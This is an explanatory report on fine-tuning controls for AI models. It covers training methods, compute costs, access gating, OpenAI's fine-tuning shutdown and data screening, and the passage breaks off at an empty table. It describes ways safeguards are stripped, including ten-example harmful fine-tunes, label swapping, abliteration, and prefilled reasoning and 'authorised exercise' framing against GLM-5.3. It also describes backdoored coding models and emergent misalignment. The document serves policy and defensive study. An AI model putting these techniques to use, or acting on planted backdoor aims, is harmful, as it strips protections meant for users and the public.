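# Controls on fine-tuning AI models: who may do it, on what data, and how unapproved fine-tuning could be stopped

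## What fine-tuning changes, who can do it, and what it costs

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a smaller dataset. Companies use it to fit a general model to a particular job. A hospital might train one on its own discharge letters, and a software firm might train one on its own code. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, teach it a dangerous skill or change the goals it tends to pursue. Developers, governments and the websites that distribute models have therefore begun to restrict fine-tuning, with controls ranging from identity checks on customers to legal penalties. How much these controls can do depends mostly on who holds the model's files and how cheaply that person can alter them.

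### Weights, pretraining and refusals

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn the text it receives into the text it produces. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training, not a programmer, sets their values, which determine what the model can do and what it tends to do.

Pretraining is the longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the true next token more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of safeguards for models that anyone can download, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining.

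A pretrained model continues text on any subject, so developers train it again to answer questions and to decline some of them. To teach refusal, they use harmful requests paired with polite rejections, along with ratings that favour rejecting. This stage is small compared with pretraining and leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) concluded from their experiments that the methods of the time made "relatively surface-level changes" to a model, which would explain why a little training in the opposite direction has such a large effect.

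Providers also place safeguards around a model, such as filters that scan the user's request or the model's answer. Fine-tuning doesn't change these safeguards, so the filters still apply when a customer fine-tunes a hosted model (one whose weights stay on the provider's servers). Casper and colleagues point out that someone running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can switch the filters off.

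### Three ways to fine-tune

A modifier is any person or organisation, other than the original developer, that changes a model's weights. The common fine-tuning methods differ in what the modifier has to supply.

In training on example answers, which specialists call supervised fine-tuning, the modifier supplies conversations with the wanted replies written out. Qi and colleagues set out the mathematics. Let θ stand for the existing weights and Δθ for the change to them. Example number i has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions to the model), a user's message uᵢ and a wanted answer aᵢ. Training looks for the Δθ that minimises

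−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where p is the probability that the altered model gives to the wanted answer. The logarithm makes very improbable answers very costly, so training pushes hardest on the replies that the original model would almost never have given. Nothing in the formula separates a good answer from a harmful one. If the wanted answers comply with harmful requests, then training makes compliance probable.

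Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labeled. It adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Someone can turn a safety dataset of this kind into one that trains against safety by swapping the labels, without writing any new harmful text.

Reinforcement learning replaces the written answers with tasks and a grader. The model attempts the tasks, the grader (a program, a set of software tests, or another model) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much refusal training relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between answers, their choices train a scoring model, and the scoring model acts as the grader. Training material for reinforcement learning is difficult to inspect because the tasks can look ordinary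 while the grader determines how the model changes.

### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, and it produces a new model as large as the original. For GPT-3, each fine-tuned variant was a 350-gigabyte file. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a far more compact way to make and record the change, called low-rank adaptation.

A model stores its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

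W' = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is a small number that the modifier picks. Multiplying B by A gives a full d-by-k table, so every entry of W can change, but not independently, because the whole change must be a combination of only r patterns. Training begins with B set to zero, so BA is zero and the altered model starts out identical to the original. Training then changes only A and B.

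A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 numbers. An adapter of rank 8 for that matrix needs only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. These sizes are realistic, since *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical dimension and uses rank 8. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288. With rank 4 and adapters on only some of the matrices, the file for one variant shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. On their benchmarks, the results matched or beat those of full fine-tuning.

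The small size of adapters makes their distribution harder to police. A 35-megabyte adapter takes up about as much space as a handful of photographs and does nothing without the base model, so a person can share a harmful change without sharing a model. The modifier can also permanently add the adapter's update, BA, to the base model's weights, W. The merged model has the same shape and size as the original and runs at the same speed, with no separate adapter to notice.

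### Five routes to altered weights

With a provider's fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets an address for querying the resulting model. The customer never holds the weights. The provider can therefore inspect the data, set the training method, test the model, monitor its use and shut it down. In the OpenAI service that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, the only training setting they could vary was the number of passes over the data.

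Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it on private or rented machines without involving the original developer. The developer learns nothing about the training data, and learns about the result only if the person who fine-tuned the model publishes it. A company that rents out the machines can tell that a customer is using them heavily, but ordinarily knows little more.

Someone with access to a model's weights can edit them directly, without training data. They find structure inside the model associated with a behaviour and change the weights to weaken it. When the behaviour is refusal, this is called abliteration, and free software automates it. Users can't do this to hosted models, because they can't access the weights. Where it is possible, a check on training data can't catch it, because there is no dataset to examine.

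Merging combines the weights of two or more compatible models, for instance by averaging them. Even the person doing the merging often doesn't know what data those models were trained on. Casper and colleagues list merging among the operations that researchers have found to impair safety, alongside pruning (deleting some weights) and quantisation (storing them less precisely). They add that researchers have not yet tried these operations as deliberate attacks on models built to resist tampering, so the evidence that such models resist tampering comes mostly from fine-tuning.

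Someone who steals a model's weights can do everything with them that someone who downloads published weights can, but the stolen model may be one its developer judged too dangerous to publish. Even if the developer discovered the theft, it would not see the data later used for training or the resulting model. The only dependable defence is to secure the servers that hold the weights.

| Route | What the modifier needs | Who else can see the training data | Who else can see the result |
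|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's fine-tuning service | An account and a dataset | The provider | The provider |
| Training on downloaded weights | The weights, a dataset and computing power | Nobody | Nobody, unless the modifier publishes it |
| Direct editing | The weights | There is no training data | Nobody, unless the modifier publishes it |
| Merging | Two or more compatible sets of weights | There is no new data, and the old data is often unknown | Nobody, unless the modifier publishes it |
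| Training on stolen weights | The stolen copy, a dataset and computing power | Nobody | Nobody, unless the modifier publishes it |

Researchers disagree about how much a provider's ability to see how its hosted models are fine-tuned reduces risk. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a 2024 Stanford policy brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues, argued that a fine-tuning service makes a hosted model nearly as risky as an open-weight one, since users could remove the safeguards from either with equal ease. That was true of the attacks they tested, but the comparison leaves out what a provider can do after a model has been modified. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which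 Casper and colleagues put at more than 3 million downloads a month. Henderson and colleagues also allowed that hosted models might prove easier to protect, though with some loss of privacy for customers. Hosting a model gives a provider a considerable advantage over publishing its weights only if the provider acts on what it can see.

### How much computing it takes

Researchers and legislators count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) supplies the usual estimate, about six operations per weight for each token of training text. Running a token forward through the model takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes about twice that. With "parameters" as another word for weights, this gives

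training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token counts again on every pass over the data. A model with 70 billion parameters and a dataset of 10 million tokens, which is several million words, need 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7, or about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take a million times as much.

The computation takes little machine time. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish the job in just under three hours, although in practice several chips would share it because so large a model does not fit in one chip's memory. Adapters shorten the time a little. Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens a second per chip when they trained GPT-3 with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, because LoRA does not calculate changes to the frozen weights.

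Removing refusals can take far fewer than 10 million tokens. One of the attacks by Qi and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on ten examples, repeated five times. If each example were 500 tokens long, the attack would take about 10^15 FLOP, roughly 1/4,000 of the compute for the run worked out above. A compute threshold low enough to cover this attack would also cover nearly all ordinary customisation.

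### Measured costs, then and now

In 2023, Qi and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem with an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading hosted model. They took ten harmful requests with harmful answers from a published collection of attacks on chatbots and submitted them to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which charged less than 20 cents for the job. They then tested the model on 330 harmful instructions they had written, thirty in each of eleven categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 grade every reply from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning raised the share of replies with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had lost a general tendency to refuse and had not just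 memorised the training answers.

Both models are long out of date, and the team reported its findings to OpenAI before publication, so the 20-cent result is weak evidence of what a hosted service would let through today. It is still good evidence that safety training can be undone with far less data than it took, since developers had used thousands or millions of examples and ten examples undid most of the training.

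In May 2026 the Financial Times used free software to remove the safeguards from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to its article, which also ran in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The software's author told the newspaper that he had done the same to another open-weight model, Google's Gemma 4, within 90 minutes of its release. The software edits a model directly, so the ten minutes include no time for collecting data or training on it. But training need not be much slower. Casper and colleagues observe that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, the attack "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". They leave open whether finding suitable data would delay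 an attacker for longer.

Costs are higher for the largest models. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in August 2026, is an open-weight model with strong hacking ability. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own weights private, edited a copy to suppress its refusals. This took about 2,200 hours of processor time, worth about $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Refusal rates fell from above 90% to around 3% and 2% on two of three standard tests, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, and ITmedia reports a rate of 12% on the third. The altered model did about as well as the original on scientific questions and scored a few per cent lower on some measures of hacking ability. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are risky,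 but other developers also released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

These prices don't include the expense of running the altered model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that running an edited GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. Hobbyists can edit Llama, but few could run the largest models at home.

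*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests. Presenting a malicious request as an authorised security exercise worked 64% of the time, and writing the opening of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time. Editing the weights raised this to 100%. For a model this lightly guarded, even a perfect ban on modifying the weights would have left most of the danger in place. Controls on fine-tuning matter most for models that hold up well against clever prompting.

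### Lost refusals, added skills, changed aims

A misaligning fine-tune is one that, by design or by accident, removes safeguards or gives a model harmful aims or habits. Loss of refusals is the cheapest damage to cause and the best documented. The model already has the harmful knowledge, so training only has to stop the model from withholding it. Henderson and colleagues stress that they never trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on bomb-making or malware, yet after ten examples on other subjects it became more willing to help with both. The severity depends on what the model knows. An evaluator can easily measure the loss of refusals by giving the model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses.

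Adding a dangerous skill takes more work, because the modifier has to find material that teaches it. This has happened with image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. With text models, the difficulty depends largely on pretraining. If the developer kept an entire scientific field out of the pretraining data, the modifier has to add that knowledge, which is harder than recovering knowledge that refusal training only suppressed. Counting refusals would not detect an added skill, so an evaluator has to test for the skill itself and needs some idea of which skill to look for.

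Fine-tuning can change a model's aims, so that it acts harmfully even when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. A modifier might train a coding assistant to slip weaknesses into the programs it writes, or to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in the conversation (a backdoor). The person harmed may well be the user, who has no reason to be suspicious. A model's aims can also change by accident, since training on a narrow task sometimes produces broad misbehaviour (emergent misalignment). Changed aims are the hardest of the harms to test for. Open-weight models often pass through several modifiers in different countries, and Casper and colleagues warn that this makes it easier for one of them to plant a backdoor and harder to establish afterwards who is to blame.

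### Careless, malicious and research modifiers

Careless modifiers do not intend harm and usually do not know when they have caused it. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students and never checks whether the original safety training survived. Even harmless training data can weaken refusals, so the tutor may end up discussing things no school would allow. Careless modifiers will heed a warning, and will run a test if someone gives them one. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommended that providers tell customers that safeguards may not outlast fine-tuning, and share tools for restoring them. Both measures are cheap, but neither stops a customer who wants to remove the safeguards.

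People who fine-tune models for malicious purposes disguise their data, open new accounts, and move to the least monitored route. Strict control of hosted fine-tuning will push them towards open-weight models, so its benefit depends on how far those models trail the hosted ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of six to twelve months. According to Kumari, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put GLM-5.3 about four months behind in hacking ability. On those figures, keeping malicious customers out of a fine-tuning service delays them by months, if developers keep releasing open weights at the present pace. That delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix the software that the next model will be able to attack.

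Some researchers modify models in the same ways attackers do, to learn how easily it works. Anthropic did this when it edited GLM-5.3, and OpenAI did it when it fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might before releasing it. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test. A research run can use the same harmful examples as an attack and cause the same loss of refusals, so checking the data or results cannot distinguish the two. They differ in who does the work and what happens to the model afterwards. Henderson and colleagues asked governments for safe harbours, which would protect researchers from legal liability if they follow agreed rules. Without some such protection, controls strict enough to stop attackers will also stop many of the researchers who test whether safeguards work.

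### Where a control can act

Controls on fine-tuning can work through permission, data, training, testing, distribution, detection or penalties. Whoever holds the weights can decide who may fine-tune them and can examine the training data before a job runs. During training, a provider can mix safety examples into the customer's data or limit how much the weights change. The developer of an open-weight model can try, before release, to make its weights resist retraining. Someone can then test the altered model before it goes into use. Model hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face that publish models and their derivatives (models made by changing another's weights), can decline to carry a model. Detection means finding the fine-tunes that these controls missed, and penalties range from a closed account to a lawsuit or a prosecution.

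A provider with a fine-tuning service directly controls who may fine-tune its models, the data they use, the training and the testing, and it can withdraw the finished model. Once weights can be downloaded, only a licence sets out who may fine-tune them, and the data, training and any testing are hidden from the developer. Model hubs, investigators and courts can act only on what they find out about. If someone modifies a downloaded model at home and shows it to nobody, the only working obstacle is any resistance the developer built into the weights before publishing them.

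## Deciding who may fine-tune, by invitation, identity check or account history

A provider that runs the training itself can turn a customer away before seeing any data. Checking customers also takes much less work than checking jobs. OpenAI opened self-service fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. If a person needed half an hour to review one job, 200,000 jobs would take 100,000 hours, or more than fifty working years for one employee. Approving a few thousand organisations is manageable by comparison. But the provider then knows only who is asking, and still has to guess what the training will do to the model.

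### From application to suspension

Access may begin with an application or an invitation. Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, opened in late 2025 with a waiting list, and the company let people in gradually. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* described this as vetting that could help prevent abuse. Some services have a lighter version of the same step. On Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business AWS rents out models from several developers, customers have to request access to a base model before they fine-tune it, according to AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?*

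The provider may then check who the applicant is. It can ask for an identity document, look the firm up in a company register, or write to the applicant at an employer's address. These checks vary in strength. A payment card links an account to somebody, but the card may be stolen. A company register proves that a firm exists, but not that the applicant works there. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* make customers responsible for ensuring that their users give accurate and complete information. That gives the company grounds to close an account opened under a false name, but it doesn't prevent someone from lying to open one.

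A contract sets out what the customer may do with the service, but the provider decides which models and training methods to offer and can restrict the riskier methods. For example, Microsoft put a form of reinforcement learning that trains a model to use the customer's own software tools in a private preview. It also offered a general tier at half the usual training price, in which a customer could run ten jobs at once. Restricting methods has some value for safety because reinforcement learning is harder to inspect than a file of example answers.

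Once training starts, the provider can keep a log that links the account to the dataset, the settings and the finished model. If the model is later found to have been used in a fraud or a cyberattack, the provider can trace it to a customer through the log, then suspend the account and switch the model off. Switching it off works only if the provider holds the only copy. Thinking Machines' terms allow customers of its Tinker service to download the models they have fine-tuned and run them elsewhere. The company can therefore control training as it would on a hosted model, but it has no more control over a downloaded copy than over any open-weight model.

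### Four kinds of access

| Arrangement | Who gets in | What the provider knows beforehand | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open self-service | Anyone who opens an account and accepts the terms | Account and payment details | A banned customer can try again under another name |
| Private preview | Customers the provider picks | Usually an existing business relationship | Newcomers may have no way in |
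| Negotiated custom training | Organisations that agree a project with the provider's staff | The purpose, the data and the people involved | Staff time makes it expensive |
| Research access | Researchers whose application the provider accepts | The institution and the proposed study | The provider chooses who examines its product |

Private previews have mostly been a stage on the way to open access. OpenAI spent a couple of months testing GPT-4o fine-tuning with "a handful of trusted partners" before offering it generally, and said it wanted to learn how they would use it. Tinker dropped its waiting list on 12 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), ending whatever protection the list had given. "Everybody can use Tinker now," Thinking Machines Lab wrote in *Tinker*, a post that also announced support for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

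Negotiated training gives a provider far more information about a project. OpenAI has offered to have its own experts and researchers work with customers on custom models. Staff who help to prepare a dataset and measure the result have a fair chance of noticing problems with either. They would also notice accidental problems, which an identity check cannot detect. But each project takes up skilled people's time, so a provider will reserve this service for customers who can pay for it.

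Research access does not always include fine-tuning. Before Thinking Machines Lab opened Tinker to everyone, its users included groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and they could all train models. The company also has a free research tier for querying models that it hosts, but it forbids users of that tier to fine-tune those models or obtain their weights. Researchers can use the free tier to study how a model answers questions, but they need fine-tuning access to study how training damages a model.

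### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-service fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in three steps, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers.

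Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI shuts down the model they are based on. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. It later added GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to the timetable, to be shut down on 14 January 2027. Anyone who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the result for little more than a week. OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months. It says that in some cases customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

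OpenAI told developers it was closing the service because it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning," according to an email quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The email said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. OpenAI gives no safety reason in the quoted passage or in its published timetable. So this is a product decision, even though it will close the service that Qi and colleagues used to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

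The order in which customers lost access also makes more sense for winding down a product than for excluding dangerous people. A hospital that fine-tuned a model in 2024 and then stopped using it would have lost access in July, while someone using a fine-tuned model to write scams every week would have kept it unless OpenAI had caught them by other means. Account history can help with security if the provider looks at what an account has done, such as past violations or disputed payments, but recent activity is a poor substitute for that record.

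Opinions differ on whether OpenAI's explanation holds for everyone. Sawers quotes Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy and considers fine-tuning too expensive, risky and slow compared with better prompts and tools. He also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems. Voss says a few specialist firms train models more than ever, with their own teams and hardware, while most developers have stopped. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for the prompt-based approach and so has an interest in the answer. In the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one customer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters replied that prompts and retrieved documents were not enough to keep a personality consistent.

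### What customers can fine-tune now

Anthropic's models have almost disappeared from the market for fine-tuning. The company announced fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, then its fastest and cheapest model, in July 2024, and it became generally available that November, according to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning any Claude model. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still lists Claude 3 Haiku as the only supported Claude model, and only in one American region, us-west-2. But the model entered its retirement period there on 10 March 2026 and shut down on 10 September, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Amazon accepts no new fine-tuning jobs once that period begins, so Sawers' statement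 in May that customers could still fine-tune Claude through Bedrock was already out of date for new jobs.

The same comparison shows that nine of the fifteen models on Amazon's list have shut down or entered retirement in the regions where customers could fine-tune them, including all seven of Meta's Llama models. Four of Amazon's Nova models and two of its Titan models remain. For reinforcement learning, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Amazon's separate SageMaker service offers more models. In March 2026 it added twelve open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, with supervised, preference and reinforcement training, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*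 (2026).

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and keeps them open to fine-tuning for longer than OpenAI does. It will offer fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini until at least 14 April 2027, and will run the finished models until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts down its own. Microsoft, too, has used account history to decide who may fine-tune. In February it extended fine-tuning of two ageing models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for current customers only (davevoutila, 2026). In April it made reinforcement learning on o4-mini available from more than thirteen regions (Microsoft, 2026). A customer turned away by OpenAI could therefore try to fine-tune much the same model through Microsoft, subject to whatever checks Microsoft applies.

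Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Two months earlier, Google Cloud had previewed reinforcement learning on Gemini models from its web console, with the customer supplying either a scoring program or a model to act as grader. Google also trains its open-weight Gemma 4 models for customers, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

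Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, in July, with full weights on Hugging Face and fine-tuning on Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) attaches conditions to the weights and to modified versions. The company can still bar someone from Tinker, but that person can download Inkling and train it on a rented machine.

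Customers of the hosted services mostly fine-tune older or lighter models. OpenAI lets them train GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, but not the GPT-6 model it recommends as the replacement. This limits the harm a bad fine-tune could do, since removing a model's refusals exposes only the knowledge it already contains. Somebody looking for the most dangerous model to alter would probably download a recent open-weight one, such as GLM-5.3, instead.

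### Gated downloads and the LLaMA leak

Developers can also restrict who may download a model's weights. Applicants enter their name and affiliation in a form, accept a licence and wait for approval, which may be automatic or may involve someone reading the form. The model hub then unlocks the files for that account. Once downloaded, the files will run on any suitable machine, including those of people who never applied for access.

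In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model for researchers, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The licence ruled out commercial use. Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anybody download the weights through a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests and kept processing applications, but it could not recall the copies, so people who had never applied could fine-tune LLaMA at home.

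A gate of this kind becomes weaker as more people pass through it. Suppose that each approved person leaks the files with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one person in a thousand would leak the model, p is 0.001, and the chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 recipients, 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000. The independence assumption is crude, and a developer that knew every recipient personally could lower p. But a model is useful to the research community only if many people have it, and one leaked copy is enough to supply everyone else.

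Access checks still have some use after a model's weights leak. The developer has a list of people to notify if a fault is found, and anyone who prefers to get the weights legitimately still sees the licence. Before a leak, the checks can delay uncontrolled access, which in LLaMA's case they did for about a week. A week is of little use for a model whose misuse would be catastrophic, and a developer worried about that should keep the weights on its own servers.

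### What a check on the customer can catch

Access checks work best against anonymous abuse. An attacker who can open unlimited accounts can keep submitting altered versions of a dataset until one gets through the provider's filters. If every account must belong to a verified person or company, a banned attacker needs a new identity to try again. Verified customers who abuse their access also risk losing their contract, their reputation or, if the conduct is criminal, their liberty, which should discourage opportunists. But well-funded attackers can get around the checks by setting up a company, recruiting someone with a clean record or breaking into a verified account.

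Trusted customers can also act in bad faith. An employee of an approved firm might use its account to add a backdoor to a model that the firm's clients rely on. Identity checks help to find that employee afterwards, but by then the model may have been in use for months. A provider that relaxes its other checks for trusted customers would make such an attack easier.

These checks do not prevent accidents. The careless maker of a school tutor in Qi and colleagues' example would pass any identity check. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 10,000 customers, of whom 20 are malicious, and that 5% of the honest ones weaken their model's refusals without noticing. An identity check that turned away 15 of the malicious customers would still leave about 500 accidentally weakened models. Each malicious model may do more harm than an accidentally weakened one, so these numbers do not show which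 problem is larger. But a provider that wants to reduce accidents has to inspect the data or test the finished model.

Checks are also less effective against malicious customers who can fine-tune a model elsewhere. If one company starts to check identities, some abusers will move to a company that does not. Amazon, Google and Thinking Machines all fine-tune open-weight models for customers, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune such models themselves. Common standards across hosted services would solve part of this problem. Checks at a single provider are most useful when its models can do something that no downloadable model can, but at present the most capable models are generally not the ones that customers may fine-tune.

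### The cost to small firms and outside researchers

Closed access affects small firms first. A large bank can negotiate a custom project or hire people to train an open-weight model. A two-person company may have neither the money nor the staff, and may have built its product on a fine-tune that it cannot move. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one developer asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired it. A customer on Google's forum had a similar problem even though Google had not closed its fine-tuning service. The customer's post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, describes a live product built on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was due to shut down on 17 June 2026, while no Gemini 3 model was yet open to supervised fine-tuning. These individual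 complaints show that a customer can follow every rule and still lose a working model because access to the next one is closed, though not how many firms are in that position.

These firms can turn to open-weight models instead. Axios reports growing demand for such models among companies that want cheaper AI they can customise and run on infrastructure they control. If hosted services' access restrictions push careful customers towards open-weight models too, more fine-tuning will happen where no provider can see it, and a provider that tightened access for safety could lose the ability to warn those customers.

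The loss to research is harder to replace. Qi and colleagues needed no invitation for their experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service in the first experiments on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. Early work on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that never mentions it, used the same service to train GPT-4.1 nano. Outsiders found all three problems in models that thousands of organisations could already customise, and they didn't need a provider to approve their research questions first.

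Much of this work could continue on open-weight models, where researchers can examine the weights as well as the answers. But experiments on a downloaded model don't show whether a particular company's data checks, training settings and final tests work. To find that out, someone outside the company has to submit a bad dataset and see what happens. Since May 2026, research groups that had never used OpenAI's fine-tuning service have been unable to run such tests there, and the published timetable makes no exception for research. Once OpenAI shuts down a hosted model, nobody outside the company can repeat earlier experiments on it.

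An invitation scheme for researchers could restore some of that access, if its terms protect their independence. A provider that picks the researchers can leave out its critics, and a contract can give it a say over what they publish. Universities will pass an identity check more easily than independent researchers, who may have no institution to vouch for them. In a better scheme, an outside body would choose the projects, and researchers would have a guaranteed right to publish after a fixed delay that gives the provider time to fix problems. The provider could still verify each researcher's identity, log the work and keep the altered models on its own servers. Legal protection is a separate matter, since one company's invitation does not bind a prosecutor.

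## Screening the training data before a job runs

In data screening, software or people inspect the submitted training data before training begins. Unlike an identity check, screening can catch careless customers as well as malicious ones. But a screener has to predict the effect of training from the text alone, and the automatic filters that providers use mostly judge whether the text looks harmful, not how training on it would change the model.

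### From upload to training

The customer starts by uploading a file. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, requires at least ten examples, each complete on its own line. This format check only establishes that the training program can read the file. It does little against misuse, because Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with just ten examples.

A classifier, a program trained to detect categories such as violence or hate, then scores the text. The provider sets the score above which an example counts as a violation, and also needs a rule for when to reject the whole file. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) describes the usual practice as rejecting datasets that contain too much flagged content. Rejecting a file over a single flagged example would be unworkable, because even a classifier that rarely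 errs will probably flag something in a large harmless dataset.

When a file fails screening, the provider can reject it, remove the flagged examples and train on the rest, or have an employee review it. Microsoft and OpenAI reject the file and leave the customer to clean it and try again. Automatic removal would save honest customers that trouble, but it could ruin their datasets, because a model meant to recognise threats needs examples of threats in its training data. If the file passes, training can begin without anyone at the provider reading it.

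### What Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon disclose

Microsoft publishes the clearest account of this screening. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, says the company checks training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. None of these categories is specifically about hacking or fraud. If the check finds content above a set severity level, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories were involved and does not charge for the job. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have configured their own content filters.

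OpenAI's guide lists thirteen safety categories, with a "predefined pass threshold" for each, but these apply to the finished model. The guide does not describe the check on the training file. Customers learn about that check from error messages, such as "The job failed due to an unsafe training file", which a developer posted on OpenAI's forum under the title *Fine-tuning blocked*.

Amazon discloses less about training data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes classifiers that look for harmful content in customers' inputs and the model's outputs. The classifiers may cover fine-tuned models, and Amazon's staff do not review the material. The page also warns that customers may have to pay for a fine-tuning job that fails because the model's responses break the terms of the model's developer. A later version, for Amazon's European cloud, mentions neither fine-tuning nor that charge.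 It allows for human review of flagged traffic on two recent Claude models, but that review covers use of the models, not training files.

| Provider | Check described in its documentation | Thresholds | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
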